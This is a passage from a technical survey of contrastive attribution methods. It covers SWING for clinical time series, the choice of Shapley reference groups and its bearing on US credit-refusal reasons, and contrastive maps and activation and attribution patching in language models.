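The reading from hour 3 stayed at 2, but its score rises by 3 because it now multiplies a 4 instead of a 1. The advertiser's unchanged price got credit in the same way, which was unhelpful because the question was why spending had gone up. But a doctor may well want to know that an old measurement has started to matter. Kim and colleagues call this part of the sum the delayed effect.

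### SWING's path through past windows

A window filled with zeros does not resemble any real patient's record, so a path that starts there takes the model through unfamiliar inputs. Kim and colleagues therefore propose Shifted Window Integrated Gradients, or SWING (the last row of the table), which starts from the patient's own past. The natural baseline is the window that ended an hour earlier, since it is real and very similar to the current one.

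If each moment has its own baseline, though, the baselines no longer cancel, and the difference between two maps may not equal the change in output. In the toy example, the output was 1 at hour 2, 2 at hour 3 and 8 at hour 4. With the previous hour as the baseline, the map at hour 3 adds up to 1 and the map at hour 4 adds up to 6. The difference is 5, but the output rose by 6 between those hours.

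SWING restores completeness by measuring both windows from both baselines. If $w_t$ is the window that ends at hour $t$, and $A(x;b)$ is again the map of $x$ against the baseline $b$, the scores are

$$\tfrac12\big[A(w_{T_2};w_{T_1-1}) - A(w_{T_1};w_{T_1-1})\big] + \tfrac12\big[A(w_{T_2};w_{T_2-1}) - A(w_{T_1};w_{T_2-1})\big]$$

Each bracket is a difference between two maps that share a baseline, so its attributions add up to the full change in the prediction. The average of the brackets therefore does too. This makes SWING a difference-of-maps method, but it uses two real windows from the patient's history as baselines instead of one artificial baseline.

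SWING also differs from ordinary Integrated Gradients in the path it takes from baseline to target. It moves from each hourly window to the next, so the path stays close to data that the patient actually produced. If the baseline and target are several hours apart, the straight line used by Integrated Gradients would pass through blends of unrelated hours. In the toy example, SWING's path from the window at hour 2 to the window at hour 4 goes through the window at hour 3.

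Swapping the two moments keeps the same four pairs of baseline and target and only reverses the subtraction, so every score changes sign. The explanation of a fall from 50% to 30% is therefore the exact negative of the explanation of a rise from 30% to 50% between the same two windows.

Like a direct comparison, SWING gives a score of zero to anything constant, such as a blood pressure that stayed dangerously low through the whole stretch. (In the toy example, the dropped reading gets zero because it equalled the one before it.)

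### How well does SWING identify what moved the prediction?

Testing such a map means replacing readings with other values. Kim and colleagues compared three replacements on MIMIC-III, using a score based on a generative model's error to measure how unrealistic the altered records were. Zeros scored 0.840, averages 0.222 and the last value carried forward 0.093. The choice also affected how good the explanation appeared. With the same SWING scores, replacing the top readings changed the prediction by 0.02812 with zeros but by 0.01298 with values carried forward. More than half of the effect with zeros may therefore have come from the unrealistic data. Kim and colleagues carried values forward in all their other tests.

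The main comparison used three real datasets. On MIMIC-III, the model used 48 hours of data on 32 variables to predict whether a patient would die within 24 hours. On PhysioNet 2019, it predicted sepsis within 12 hours. The third, Activity, contains recordings of people walking, sitting, falling and so on. There were also two artificial datasets. The table shows results for predictions one hour apart on MIMIC-III, with the changes in thousandths. The last column is the correlation between the size of a reading's score and the change caused by removing that reading.

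| Method | Change from removing the top 50 readings (higher is better) | Change from removing the bottom 50 (lower is better) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 | 0.40 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 | 0.21 |
| TIMING | 14.99 | 31.22 | 0.19 |
| DeepLIFT | 13.58 | 35.96 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.42 | 33.55 | 0.17 |
| Dynamask | 11.72 | 53.07 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 2.26 | 32.46 | 0.02 |

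(WinIT and TIMING are methods designed for time series, and LIME fits a simple model around one prediction.)

SWING also led on these three measures for PhysioNet 2019 and Activity, and on MIMIC-III when Kim and colleagues replaced the model with a convolutional network or a transformer. The middle column of the table shows its clearest advantage. Removing the 50 readings that SWING ranked lowest changed the prediction little, whereas with every other method in the table, removing the bottom 50 changed the prediction more than removing the top 50 did.

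SWING's advantage shrinks as the gap between the two moments grows. When they were 24 hours apart, removing SWING's top readings changed the prediction by 41.07 thousandths, compared with 45.75 for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 58.83 for TIMING. SWING still did best on the bottom readings, where a smaller change is better, with 60.29 against 97.93 for TIMING. Averaging over baselines accounts for part of the loss. Without it, SWING did better on the top readings (55.01) but worse on the bottom ones (71.01), and its scores no longer added up to the change in the prediction.

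On an artificial dataset where a spike changed the label two steps later, removing the top-ranked readings changed the prediction by 426.69 for WinIT and 317.95 for SWING. But removing the lowest-ranked readings changed it by 398.05 for WinIT and 3.35 for SWING, so WinIT's ranking was hardly informative. This is a good reason to check both ends of a ranking.

As with DeltaSHAP, the test resembles the method, since both replace current values with values from the recent past. Kim and colleagues also checked some cases against medical knowledge. SWING attributed a rise in risk to a sharp drop in systolic blood pressure in one case, and a fall in risk to better oxygen levels in another. They did not test whether the explanations help doctors. SWING took 0.35 seconds per explanation, which is slower than Integrated Gradients (0.08 seconds) but fast enough for hourly monitoring.

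### When the model changes as well

The monitoring methods assume that the same model made both predictions. If the hospital retrains its model in between, $g$ no longer describes what happened, because it runs one model on both windows. The bank's approach still works if both versions accept the same inputs. Suppose the old model gave a patient a risk of 20% yesterday and the new one gives 50% today. The hospital also runs the old model on today's data, which gives 30%, and the new model on yesterday's, which gives 35%. Averaged over both orders of switching the data and the model, the new data account for 12.5 points of the rise and the new model for 17.5. More than half of the apparent deterioration would then come from the retraining.

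This divides the change between the data and the model but doesn't explain what the new model learned. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) notes that most explanation methods assume fixed data and a fixed model, and that attempts to go further often just repeat a static method at different times. Stefanowski and colleagues have instead compared the examples that best represent a model's predictions before and after a shift in the data. They have also tracked over time the smallest changes that would alter the decisions for groups of similar cases. Existing quality measures assess an explanation at a single moment, and Stefanowski regards evaluating how explanations change over time as one of the hardest open problems.

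## Should a case be compared with one other case or with a group?

An obvious comparison for a patient's latest record is the same patient's record from an hour earlier. A refused loan applicant usually has no such obvious comparison, so someone has to choose one. It could be a single approved applicant, everyone who was approved, those who were only just approved, or everyone who applied.

Suppose the lender uses an additive scorecard with points for income, debts and length of credit history, where lower debts earn more points. An applicant needs 70 points to pass. The refused applicant has 20 for each feature, 60 in total. The lender approved six of the 24 other applicants. Three of them only just passed, with 72 points each. Their points for income, debts and history were (20, 20, 32), (20, 40, 12) and (20, 36, 16). The other three had much higher incomes. Because the model is additive,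 a feature's attribution is the refused applicant's points for it minus the comparison group's average.

| Compared with | Group's average points | Income | Debts | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first approved applicant | 20, 20, 32 | 0 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| The three who only just passed | 20, 32, 20 | 0 | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| All six approved applicants | 36, 28, 21 | −16 | −8 | −1 | −25 |
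| All 24 other applicants | 18, 19, 18 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The main reason for the refusal is a short history, high debts or a low income, depending on the row. The last row, which compares the applicant with everyone, contains no reason for the refusal. This lender refuses most people and the applicant scored better than average, so that comparison explains why the score was fairly good.

### Averaging over a group

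Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved that a Shapley attribution against a reference group is the average of the attributions against its members. If $\phi_i(x; r)$ is feature $i$'s Baseline Shapley score for input $x$ with the single reference $r$, then for a group $R$

$$\phi_i(x; R) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \phi_i(x; r).$$

To compare a case $x$ with a group, one fills in the absent features from each member in turn and averages the model's outputs. Because the Shapley value is linear, this gives the same scores as comparing $x$ with each member separately and averaging the attributions. The scores add up to the model's output for $x$ minus its average output for the group.

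Comparing $x$ with each member of a group differs from comparing it with the group's average member. Suppose a model multiplies two features and the group's members are (1, 3) and (3, 1). The model outputs 3 for each member but 4 for their average, (2, 2). If $x$ is an applicant at (1, 1), its output is 1, so the gap to explain is 2 against each member and 3 against the average, which isn't a real applicant.

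### What the average hides

In the loan example, history gets a score of zero when the refused applicant is compared with the three applicants who only just passed as a group. When he or she is compared with each of them separately, history gets −12, 8 and 4. The refused applicant had a much shorter history than one of them and a longer one than the other two, so the scores cancel in the group comparison.

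Merrick and Taly found the same thing in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. It predicted 210 rentals for nine o'clock one evening, compared with an average prediction of 151 over the data. The hour accounted for only 3 of the difference, while temperature accounted for 47. Yet in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, the hour had the largest score of any feature, positive or negative. When they grouped the comparisons by their attributions, the hour's score was 140 against a group of mostly quiet hours and −247 against a group of busy ones.

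The averaging result also gives a confidence interval. If one draws $N$ members at random from a large group, and feature $i$'s scores against them have a mean of $\bar{\phi}_i$ and a standard deviation of $s_i$, the 95% interval is

$$\bar{\phi}_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

This needs no extra model runs, because the individual scores already exist. If the Shapley values are themselves estimates from random feature orders, drawing new orders for each member lets the same formula cover both sources of error. With 100 random references, the hour's average score in the bicycle model was −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the whole test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. (The standard KernelSHAP software warns users who supply more than 100 references.)

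A narrow interval shows that the average is known precisely, but the individual scores can still cancel, as they do here, making the average a poor summary. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the scores before relying on their average and, if the spread is large, reporting separate averages for clusters of similar comparisons.

### Four attributions for one mover

Different Shapley methods can disagree about the same input and model because they use different references. In Merrick and Taly's example, a program recommends whether a moving company should hire an applicant. Its two features are whether the applicant is male and whether they lift well. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women, none of whom lift well.

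One model recommends every man, and the other recommends only men who lift well. Both output 1 for a man who lifts well, and the table shows how four methods explain that output.

| Method | Source of values for absent features | Every man: male, lifting | Men who lift well: male, lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, as first defined | Applicants who match on the known features | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
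| KernelSHAP | All applicants | 0.10, 0 | 0.050, 0.450 |
| QII | All applicants, each feature drawn separately | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| IME | Every possible combination, equally often | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

The averaging result explains KernelSHAP's numbers for the second model. Against a woman who lifts poorly, each feature gets one half. Against a man who lifts poorly, lifting gets the full 1. Against another man who lifts well, both features get zero. Weighting these by 10%, 40% and 50% gives 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. Being male gets little credit because most of the references are men, even though the model requires it just as strictly as lifting.

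IME treats the two features equally, which looks right for a model that requires both. But a quarter of its references are women who lift well, even though the data contain no such women.

The original version of SHAP doesn't fit the averaging result, because its references change with the features already known. Once the applicant is known to lift well, only men remain among the references, so lifting appears to raise the output of a model that ignores it. An auditor who saw equal scores of 0.05 could easily miss that the first model selects on sex alone.

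### Letting the person who asks choose

Merrick and Taly conclude that the reference group is part of the question and the person asking should choose it deliberately. For example, a student who asks why grading software gave an essay a B+ would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, not with every essay in the pool.

They tried this on a model that predicts whether borrowers from Lending Club, an online lending company, will default. The model gave a high-income applicant a default risk of 0.28, which was too high for approval because only the 15% of applications with the lowest predicted risk were accepted (the paper's appendix gives 20%).

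| Compared with | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Recently opened accounts come first in both rows, so the choice of group didn't change the main reason. But the gap to explain grew by 0.09, and 0.07 of that went to three features that had scored zero in the comparison with all applications. The confidence intervals were no wider than ±0.0007, so sampling error can't explain the change. An applicant who saw only the first row would conclude that credit score, income and debt had nothing to do with the refusal.

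The zero for the debt-to-income ratio is also partly the result of opposite effects cancelling out. In one cluster, with about a quarter of all applications, the ratio raised the predicted risk by 0.04. In two others, which together held 29% of applications, it lowered the risk by 0.05 and 0.06.

A badly chosen group can also give one feature almost all of the attribution. Another of Merrick and Taly's models predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and it gave a well-educated person a low prediction. When they explained this prediction using every possible combination of values as the reference, capital gains accounted for almost the entire gap, −0.79. The person had no capital gains, but neither did over 90% of the people in the data.

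### Are Shapley values contrastive explanations?

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) accept that Shapley values can be read as answers to a contrastive question, but doubt that they are good answers. When the reference is everyone, the question becomes why the model gave this output rather than its average output, and there may be no case with that average. For example, the second mover model outputs only 0 or 1, so no applicant could get its average of 0.5.

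Kumar and colleagues also object to averaging over every order of switching the features. Each switch is a small contrast, and people want the contrast that matters to them, not the average of all possible contrasts. They borrow an example from Lipton about beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. When asked why one beetle has long wings and another doesn't, people would rather cite the temperature, which is necessary, than either mutation, since the other mutation would have had the same effect. A Shapley value instead splits the credit between the temperature and the mutations.

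Choosing the references deliberately answers the first objection, because approved applicants are real people with real scores. It can also answer much of the second. Comparing the beetle with another that has the same mutation but lived at a different temperature gives the mutation zero credit and the temperature all of it. This requires a suitable reference case, and the person asking must know which contrast they want.

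Comparing a case with one other case doesn't show what changing a single feature would do when several features differ and interact. Suppose a lender approves only people with both a high income and low debts. If an applicant with neither is compared with someone who has both, the Shapley value assigns each feature half of the gap between the two predictions. But paying off the debts alone would not get the loan approved. Kumar and colleagues make this point about Merrick and Taly's approach in particular. The Shapley value averages several contributions, and the effect of changing only the applicant's debts to the approved person's level is just one of them, so the score for debts doesn't predict what paying them off would achieve.

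### Choosing a group by its predictions

*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) makes a similar argument for Integrated Gradients. If the question is why a lender rejected an application rather than accepting it, the natural reference group is the accepted applications. For someone who asks only why a prediction isn't typical, Hentschel proposes a reference group of real cases whose predictions are close to the average.

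Comparing a case with others whose predictions are near average can give a different answer from comparing it with everyone, even though both groups have the same average prediction and so leave the same gap to explain. In Hentschel's example, the model is $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, and both features are drawn from a standard normal distribution. Averaged over a million cases, both features score zero against everyone. Against the near-average group, $x_1$ scores 0.44 and $x_2$ scores −0.44, because cases in that group tend to have an unusually high $x_2$.

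Hentschel's *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026), which gives the Shapley version, also covers decisions with a cut-off. To explain why a case fell on one side, one compares it with real cases that scored just above or below the cut-off. The attributions then add up to roughly the case's distance from the cut-off, which for the refused applicant would be the 10 missing points.

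Counterfactual SHAP, which Albini, Long and colleagues published in 2022, also works near the cut-off. As Hentschel describes it, the method generates altered versions of the case that would get the other decision and uses them as the reference group. The refused applicant is compared with approved versions of themselves, which suits a question about what would have to be different. However, generating plausible versions becomes difficult with many features. Hentschel avoids this difficulty by using real cases, but compares every applicant with the same group, however little they resemble its members.

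Choosing the group by a fixed rule also makes the explanation repeatable. When Hentschel explained a digit classifier with two random groups of 100 images, the explanations shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels on average. A fixed group removes that variation, but retraining the model or collecting new data can still change the explanation. Fixing the group also doesn't show that it suits the question.

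### Comparing one person with two groups

*Procedural fairness* means that a model reaches its decisions in the same way for different groups, such as men and women. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, measure this by comparing the same person with two reference groups. For someone who repaid a loan, they compute one Integrated Gradients map against the average man who repaid and another against the average woman who repaid. They rescale both maps and treat the distance between them as a sign of unfairness. Their training method, FairX, penalises this distance along with differences in error rates between the groups.

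On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, FairX reduced the average distance from 0.190 to 0.066 and the gap in error rates from 0.333 to 0.120. A standard measure of predictive performance barely changed. Across 140 trained models on four datasets, the gap in error rates explained only about 6% of the variation in the distance, so equal error rates don't guarantee similar maps.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the main comparison gives a distance of 0.193 without fairness terms and 0.034 with FairX. But in a separate test on the same data, a model trained without those terms scored 0.030.

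A deeper problem with treating the distance as unfairness is that two groups' maps can differ even when the model applies the same rule to everybody, as the additive scorecard does. If men have higher incomes on average and women have longer credit histories, an applicant's map against the average man will differ from the map against the average woman. The distance therefore reflects differences between the groups as well as any difference in how the model treats them. Reducing it may push the model away from features on which the groups differ, which may be desirable but isn't the same as making the model's reasoning consistent. Popoola and Sheppard also use average people as baselines, and these may be as unreal as the one at (2, 2).

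### The comparison groups in US lending rules

American lenders face this choice when they explain why they refused credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons when a lender uses a credit scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark, or it can use the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results to either of these.

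For an additive scorecard, comparing an applicant's points on each factor with a group's average is exactly a Shapley attribution against that group. The commentary's first method gives the refused applicant one reason, debts. Its second method gives none, because the applicant was above average on all three factors. Comparing the applicant with all approved applicants would put income first, but the commentary doesn't mention that method. A lender could use it only if its results were close enough to those of one of the two named methods, and here they aren't.

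The commentary assumes that each factor has its own score, so a lender whose model has interactions between factors must choose an attribution method as well as a comparison group.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but the commentary still names both groups. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of April 22 removed the "effects test" and stated that the Act doesn't recognise liability for disparate impact, where a neutral policy harms one group more than another. It also changed the rules on discouraging applicants and special credit programmes. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as July 21. A second rule that year concerned small-business lending, according to the consultancy KPMG (2026).

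Under these rules the lender chooses the group, whereas Merrick and Taly would leave the choice to the applicant. The lender must still give the actual reasons and include every principal one. But the commentary doesn't require the notice to name the comparison group, and a lender may write just "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant. *We need to explain our explanations* proposes a standard card for Shapley values in general, which would disclose the assumptions and settings behind each explanation. With such a card, the refused applicant could at least see that "debts" came from a comparison with people who had only just passed.

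## How are two prompts compared inside a language model?

To explain why a loan was refused, we have to choose other applicants for comparison. With a language model, we first have to choose another possible output to compare with the one it gave. The model reads a prompt and scores tens of thousands of candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word), so the reason it chose one depends on which alternative the person asking has in mind.

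*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary attribution maps usually give the highest score to the last word, here "from". That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". The contrastive map highlighted "dog" when Yin and Neubig compared "barking" with "crying", and "stop" when they compared it with "walking".

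These maps explain the margin between the chosen token $t$ and an alternative $u$. In the version that erases one token at a time, token $i$ scores

$$S_i = \big[f_t(x) - f_u(x)\big] - \big[f_t(x_{\neg i}) - f_u(x_{\neg i})\big],$$

where $x_{\neg i}$ is the prompt with token $i$ zeroed out. This is the ordinary map for $t$ minus the ordinary map for $u$. The same holds for gradient times input, which multiplies each token's embedding by its gradient. A third version, the gradient norm, adds up the absolute values of the gradient for each token. There one has to subtract the gradients first, because taking absolute values discards the signs.

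Yin and Neubig also grouped alternatives with similar maps. When the chosen word was "he", the alternatives "she", "her" and "herself" were in one cluster, so mostly the same words in the prompt separate "he" from each of them.

### Do contrastive maps mark the right words?

Attribution maps can be partly checked against grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" makes "themselves" right and "herself" wrong. Yin and Neubig used 12 sets of such sentences and checked how highly each map ranked the deciding word. Contrastive maps did better overall than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction.

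The benefit to people was small. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had ranked higher. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient-times-input maps, and 65.6% with contrastive gradient-times-input maps. With erasure maps, accuracy was 63.1% for the ordinary version and 64.6% for the contrastive one.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) compared several contrastive methods with two of their own, Logit and ALTI-Logit, in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. Each layer of a language model adds vectors to a running total, from which the model computes its final scores. Logit measures how much the vector at each token's position added to the margin. ALTI-Logit also accounts for the mixture of information from several tokens that each position holds after a few layers.

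The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2. The score is the average of 1/rank for the deciding word, so a score of 1 means that word always ranked first. In the name task, the model must predict who receives something, and the deciding word is that person's name earlier in the sentence.

| Method | Names | Verb agrees with a distant subject | "This" or "these" before a noun | Verb needs a living agent |
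|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.646 | 0.499 |
| Logit | 1.000 | 0.802 | 0.737 | 0.386 |
| Erasure | 0.865 | 0.557 | 0.350 | 0.492 |
| Gradient norm | 0.860 | 0.617 | 0.363 | 0.751 |
| Gradient times input | 0.111 | 0.363 | 0.387 | 0.409 |
| Random | 0.245 | 0.488 | 0.459 | 0.381 |

One of the two new methods came first or tied for first on 12 of the 14 datasets. Gradient times input scored below random on nine of the 14, so taking the margin does not fix a poor attribution method.

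A model can also get the grammar right by using a different cue, so Ferrando and colleagues left out two sets of sentences. In "Many people have", for example, either "many" or "people" could determine the verb form. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, avoided the problem by testing whether changing the marked words changes the prediction. They had Gemma-2b, a small Google model, classify texts, then masked the 10% of tokens that a map ranked highest. A second language model filled the gaps with fluent text meant to change the label. If the label stayed the same, they masked another 10%, up to half the text.

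With a Gemma trained to label short texts positive or negative, and one of the three editing models, the gradient norm needed 33.5% of tokens masked on average, erasure 35.5% and random scores 44.6%. Integrated Gradients needed 45.7%, no better than random, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five integration steps and rescaled the two words' maps before subtracting them, so the scores no longer added up to the margin. With an off-the-shelf Gemma, the best method needed 40.8% on the same texts, against 44.8% for random scores, and no method consistently beat random on news topics. Every map was contrastive, so the test doesn't show whether the contrast itself helped.

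Fluent replacements mattered for the off-the-shelf model. When words were erased instead, between 20% and 81% of the texts were abnormal, depending on the attribution method, by a standard that 99% of the original texts met. With fluent replacements, 1% to 11% were abnormal by the same standard.

### Exchanging activations between two prompts

A map over words shows which parts of a prompt mattered, but not which parts of the model used them. To find those parts of the model, researchers compare its activations, the numbers its components output, on two prompts that differ in one detail. For example, after "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the next word should be "Mary". If the second sentence begins with "Mary" instead, the next word should be "John".

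Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the standard experiment. One runs the model on the second prompt, $x'$, and saves its activations. One then runs it on the first prompt, $x$, but overwrites the activation of one component $c$ with the saved value and lets all later components recompute. The effect is the change in the margin $m$, here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John":

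$$\Delta_c = m\big(x;\ a_c \leftarrow a_c(x')\big) - m(x)$$

The patched run mixes the two prompts inside the network instead of at the input. Each patch starts from an unaltered run, so the effects don't have to add up to the gap between the two prompts. Suppose two attention heads together produce a margin of 4 on $x$ and 0 on $x'$.

| | Margin lost by copying one head from $x'$ into $x$ | Margin gained by copying one head from $x$ into $x'$ | Average |
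|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads are needed | 4 for each | 0 for each | 2 for each |
| Either head is enough | 0 for each | 4 for each | 2 for each |

Copying a component into $x$ tests whether it is necessary, and copying it into $x'$ tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can find different components. With only two components, averaging both directions gives each component's Shapley value, and these values do add up to the gap.

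Redundant heads can hide how important a head is. In the task with names, researchers found backup heads that take over when they disable a head that copies the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups make up for about 70% of the loss, which would make the original head appear only about 30% as important as it is.

A model's components also work in sequence, unlike the columns of a loan application. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented example, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Copying the neuron's activation into a run on random words restores the prediction without also copying the head's activation, because the neuron's activation already includes the head's effect. The prediction is not restored if only the head's activation is copied.

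Heimersheim and Nanda trust the margin more than other measures, but it can still mislead when a patch copies activations into the run on $x'$. The model strongly favours the wrong name on $x'$, so a patch that only damages the model can move the margin towards zero and look like a partial recovery.

### Zero, the average or the other prompt's value

One can also set an activation to zero or to its average over many texts instead of copying it from a second prompt. This is again a choice between a neutral baseline and a direct comparison, and the direct comparison again misses features that the two inputs share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Copying activations between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses any component that encodes that the answer is a country, because that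 component has the same effect in both prompts.

In a toy version, the margin (the score for "Germany" minus the score for "America") is the product of two components' activations. The country component's activation is 2 on both prompts and averages 0.5 over ordinary text. The leader component's activation is 3 for Merkel, −3 for Biden and 0 on average. The margin on the Merkel prompt is therefore 6, and the table shows how much each replacement changes it.

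| Replacement | Country component | Leader component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −6 | −6 |
| Average | −4.5 | −6 |
| Value on the Biden prompt | 0 | −12 |

To find what both predictions depend on, a researcher should replace activations with zero or a broad average on each prompt and look for components that matter in both. Exchanging activations between the prompts is better for finding what separates the predictions. It also tends to keep activations closer to their normal range, whereas zero has no special meaning for most components. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, exchanges activations between a preferred and a rejected answer by default and recommends zeros only when there is no such pair.

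An average isn't always neutral. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing an activation with its average over a set of prompts removes only what varies within the set. If the average were taken over prompts about national leaders, the country component would still be 2 and would appear irrelevant, as in the exchange. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that inserting an average activation also differs from making many exchanges and averaging their effects, much as comparing a loan applicant with the average applicant differs from comparing them with many applicants and averaging the results.

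The choice of second prompt also affects which components the comparison reveals. Changing the milk sentence to "Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave" changes the answer from "Mary" to "John", but in both versions the answer is the name mentioned second. The comparison therefore misses a component that tracks the position of the answer. If only the second sentence changes, the answer moves from the second name to the first, and the comparison reveals that component.

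### Estimating the effect with a gradient

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, and patching each one takes a separate run. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

$$\hat\Delta_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\!\top}\,\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

For a connection, the formula uses the sender's activations and the gradient at the receiver's input. Either way, it extrapolates from the margin's rate of change at $x$, so saturation causes errors, as it does in a gradient map. Suppose a component's activation $a$ is 3 on $x$ and 0 on $x'$, and the margin is $4\min(a, 1)$. Patching the activation from $x'$ into the run on $x$ lowers the margin from 4 to 0. But the gradient at an activation of 3 is zero, so the estimated change is $-3 \times 0 = 0$. For the reverse patch, the gradient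 at 0 is 4, so the estimated gain is 12 when the true gain is 4.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single gradient with an average over $n$ points between the two prompts, as in Integrated Gradients:

$$\hat\Delta_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\!\top}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial m\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

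The points are blends of the prompts' token embeddings, since there is no text halfway between "John" and "Mary". If the activation in the example changes evenly along the path, the gradient is 4 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the average gradient, 4/3, by −3 gives the correct −4. With five steps, the number Hanna and colleagues chose, the gradient is 4 at only one point and the estimate is −2.4, which is still much closer to −4 than zero is.

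This average estimates something slightly different from the effect of a patch, because the path changes every component at once. Suppose the margin is 4 times the product of two heads' activations, and both activations fall from 1 to 0. Patching either head alone lowers the margin by 4, and the single gradient correctly gives −4 for each. The averaged gradient gives each head −2, splitting the total change between them. This may be why Hanna and colleagues found that averaging didn't consistently reduce the estimation error. The averaged scores did correlate more strongly with the true effects on all six of their tasks, with correlations always above 0.8.

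### How faithful are the resulting circuits?

Hanna and colleagues used the scores to build circuits for GPT-2 small. They then ran the model on $x$ while giving every connection outside the circuit its activation from $x'$. If $b$ and $b'$ are the whole model's results on the two prompts and $m$ is the result with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is $(m - b')/(b - b')$. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit preserves the full difference between the prompts.

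Averaging the gradient helped most with matching a verb to its subject, where the single-gradient circuits had no faithfulness until they included 1,000 connections. At 100 and 200 connections, nothing remained of those circuits after Hanna and colleagues removed dead ends. The averaged version gave a high score to one essential connection, from the input to the first block of neurons. Its circuits were also at least 0.2 higher in faithfulness at every size for naming a capital's country, and about 0.1 higher at small sizes for predicting a year later than a given one.

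On the task with names, both estimates levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the margin, while circuits from actual patching quickly passed 0.8. But in a task about categories, such as "gems" for diamonds, a circuit of 2,000 connections reached full faithfulness with averaged gradients of the KL divergence, which measures the change in the model's whole output distribution. Neither circuit based on actual patching did as well. Hanna and colleagues warn that the better circuit might have missed components that lower performance. The single gradient can't use this measure, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at $x$. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that faithfulness tests often use the same divergence, so scores based on it directly optimise what the test measures.

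These scores measure only how well a circuit accounts for the difference between the prompts. Components outside the circuit keep their activations from $x'$, so any computation the prompts share stays intact. A circuit can therefore score 1 even if it can't do the task by itself.

The same test can show whether two tasks share a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on every other task and rescaled the result by the score of that task's own circuit. The components of the category and capital circuits overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.20 on categories. Two number tasks had a similar overlap, 0.64, but worked well with each other's circuits, so overlap alone couldn't have distinguished these cases.

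### How good are the estimates, and can they be corrected?

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates for individual connections explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as the true effects. The fit also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and true effects in two models that turn images and instructions into actions. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, so the estimates should be checked separately in each model.

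An obvious suspect was layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations throughout the network. But in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), a version of GPT-2 trained to work without this step had very similar errors. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the patched neuron itself was almost unrelated to the curvature that matters, and correcting with it made the estimates much worse. They instead add a second-order term for the whole network:

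$$\hat\Delta_c + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta, \qquad \delta = a_c(x') - a_c(x)$$

Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of the measured output, such as the margin, with respect to the activation. For large changes, they split the patch into several steps and correct each one. This would be necessary in the flat example above, where the second derivative at $x$ is also zero.

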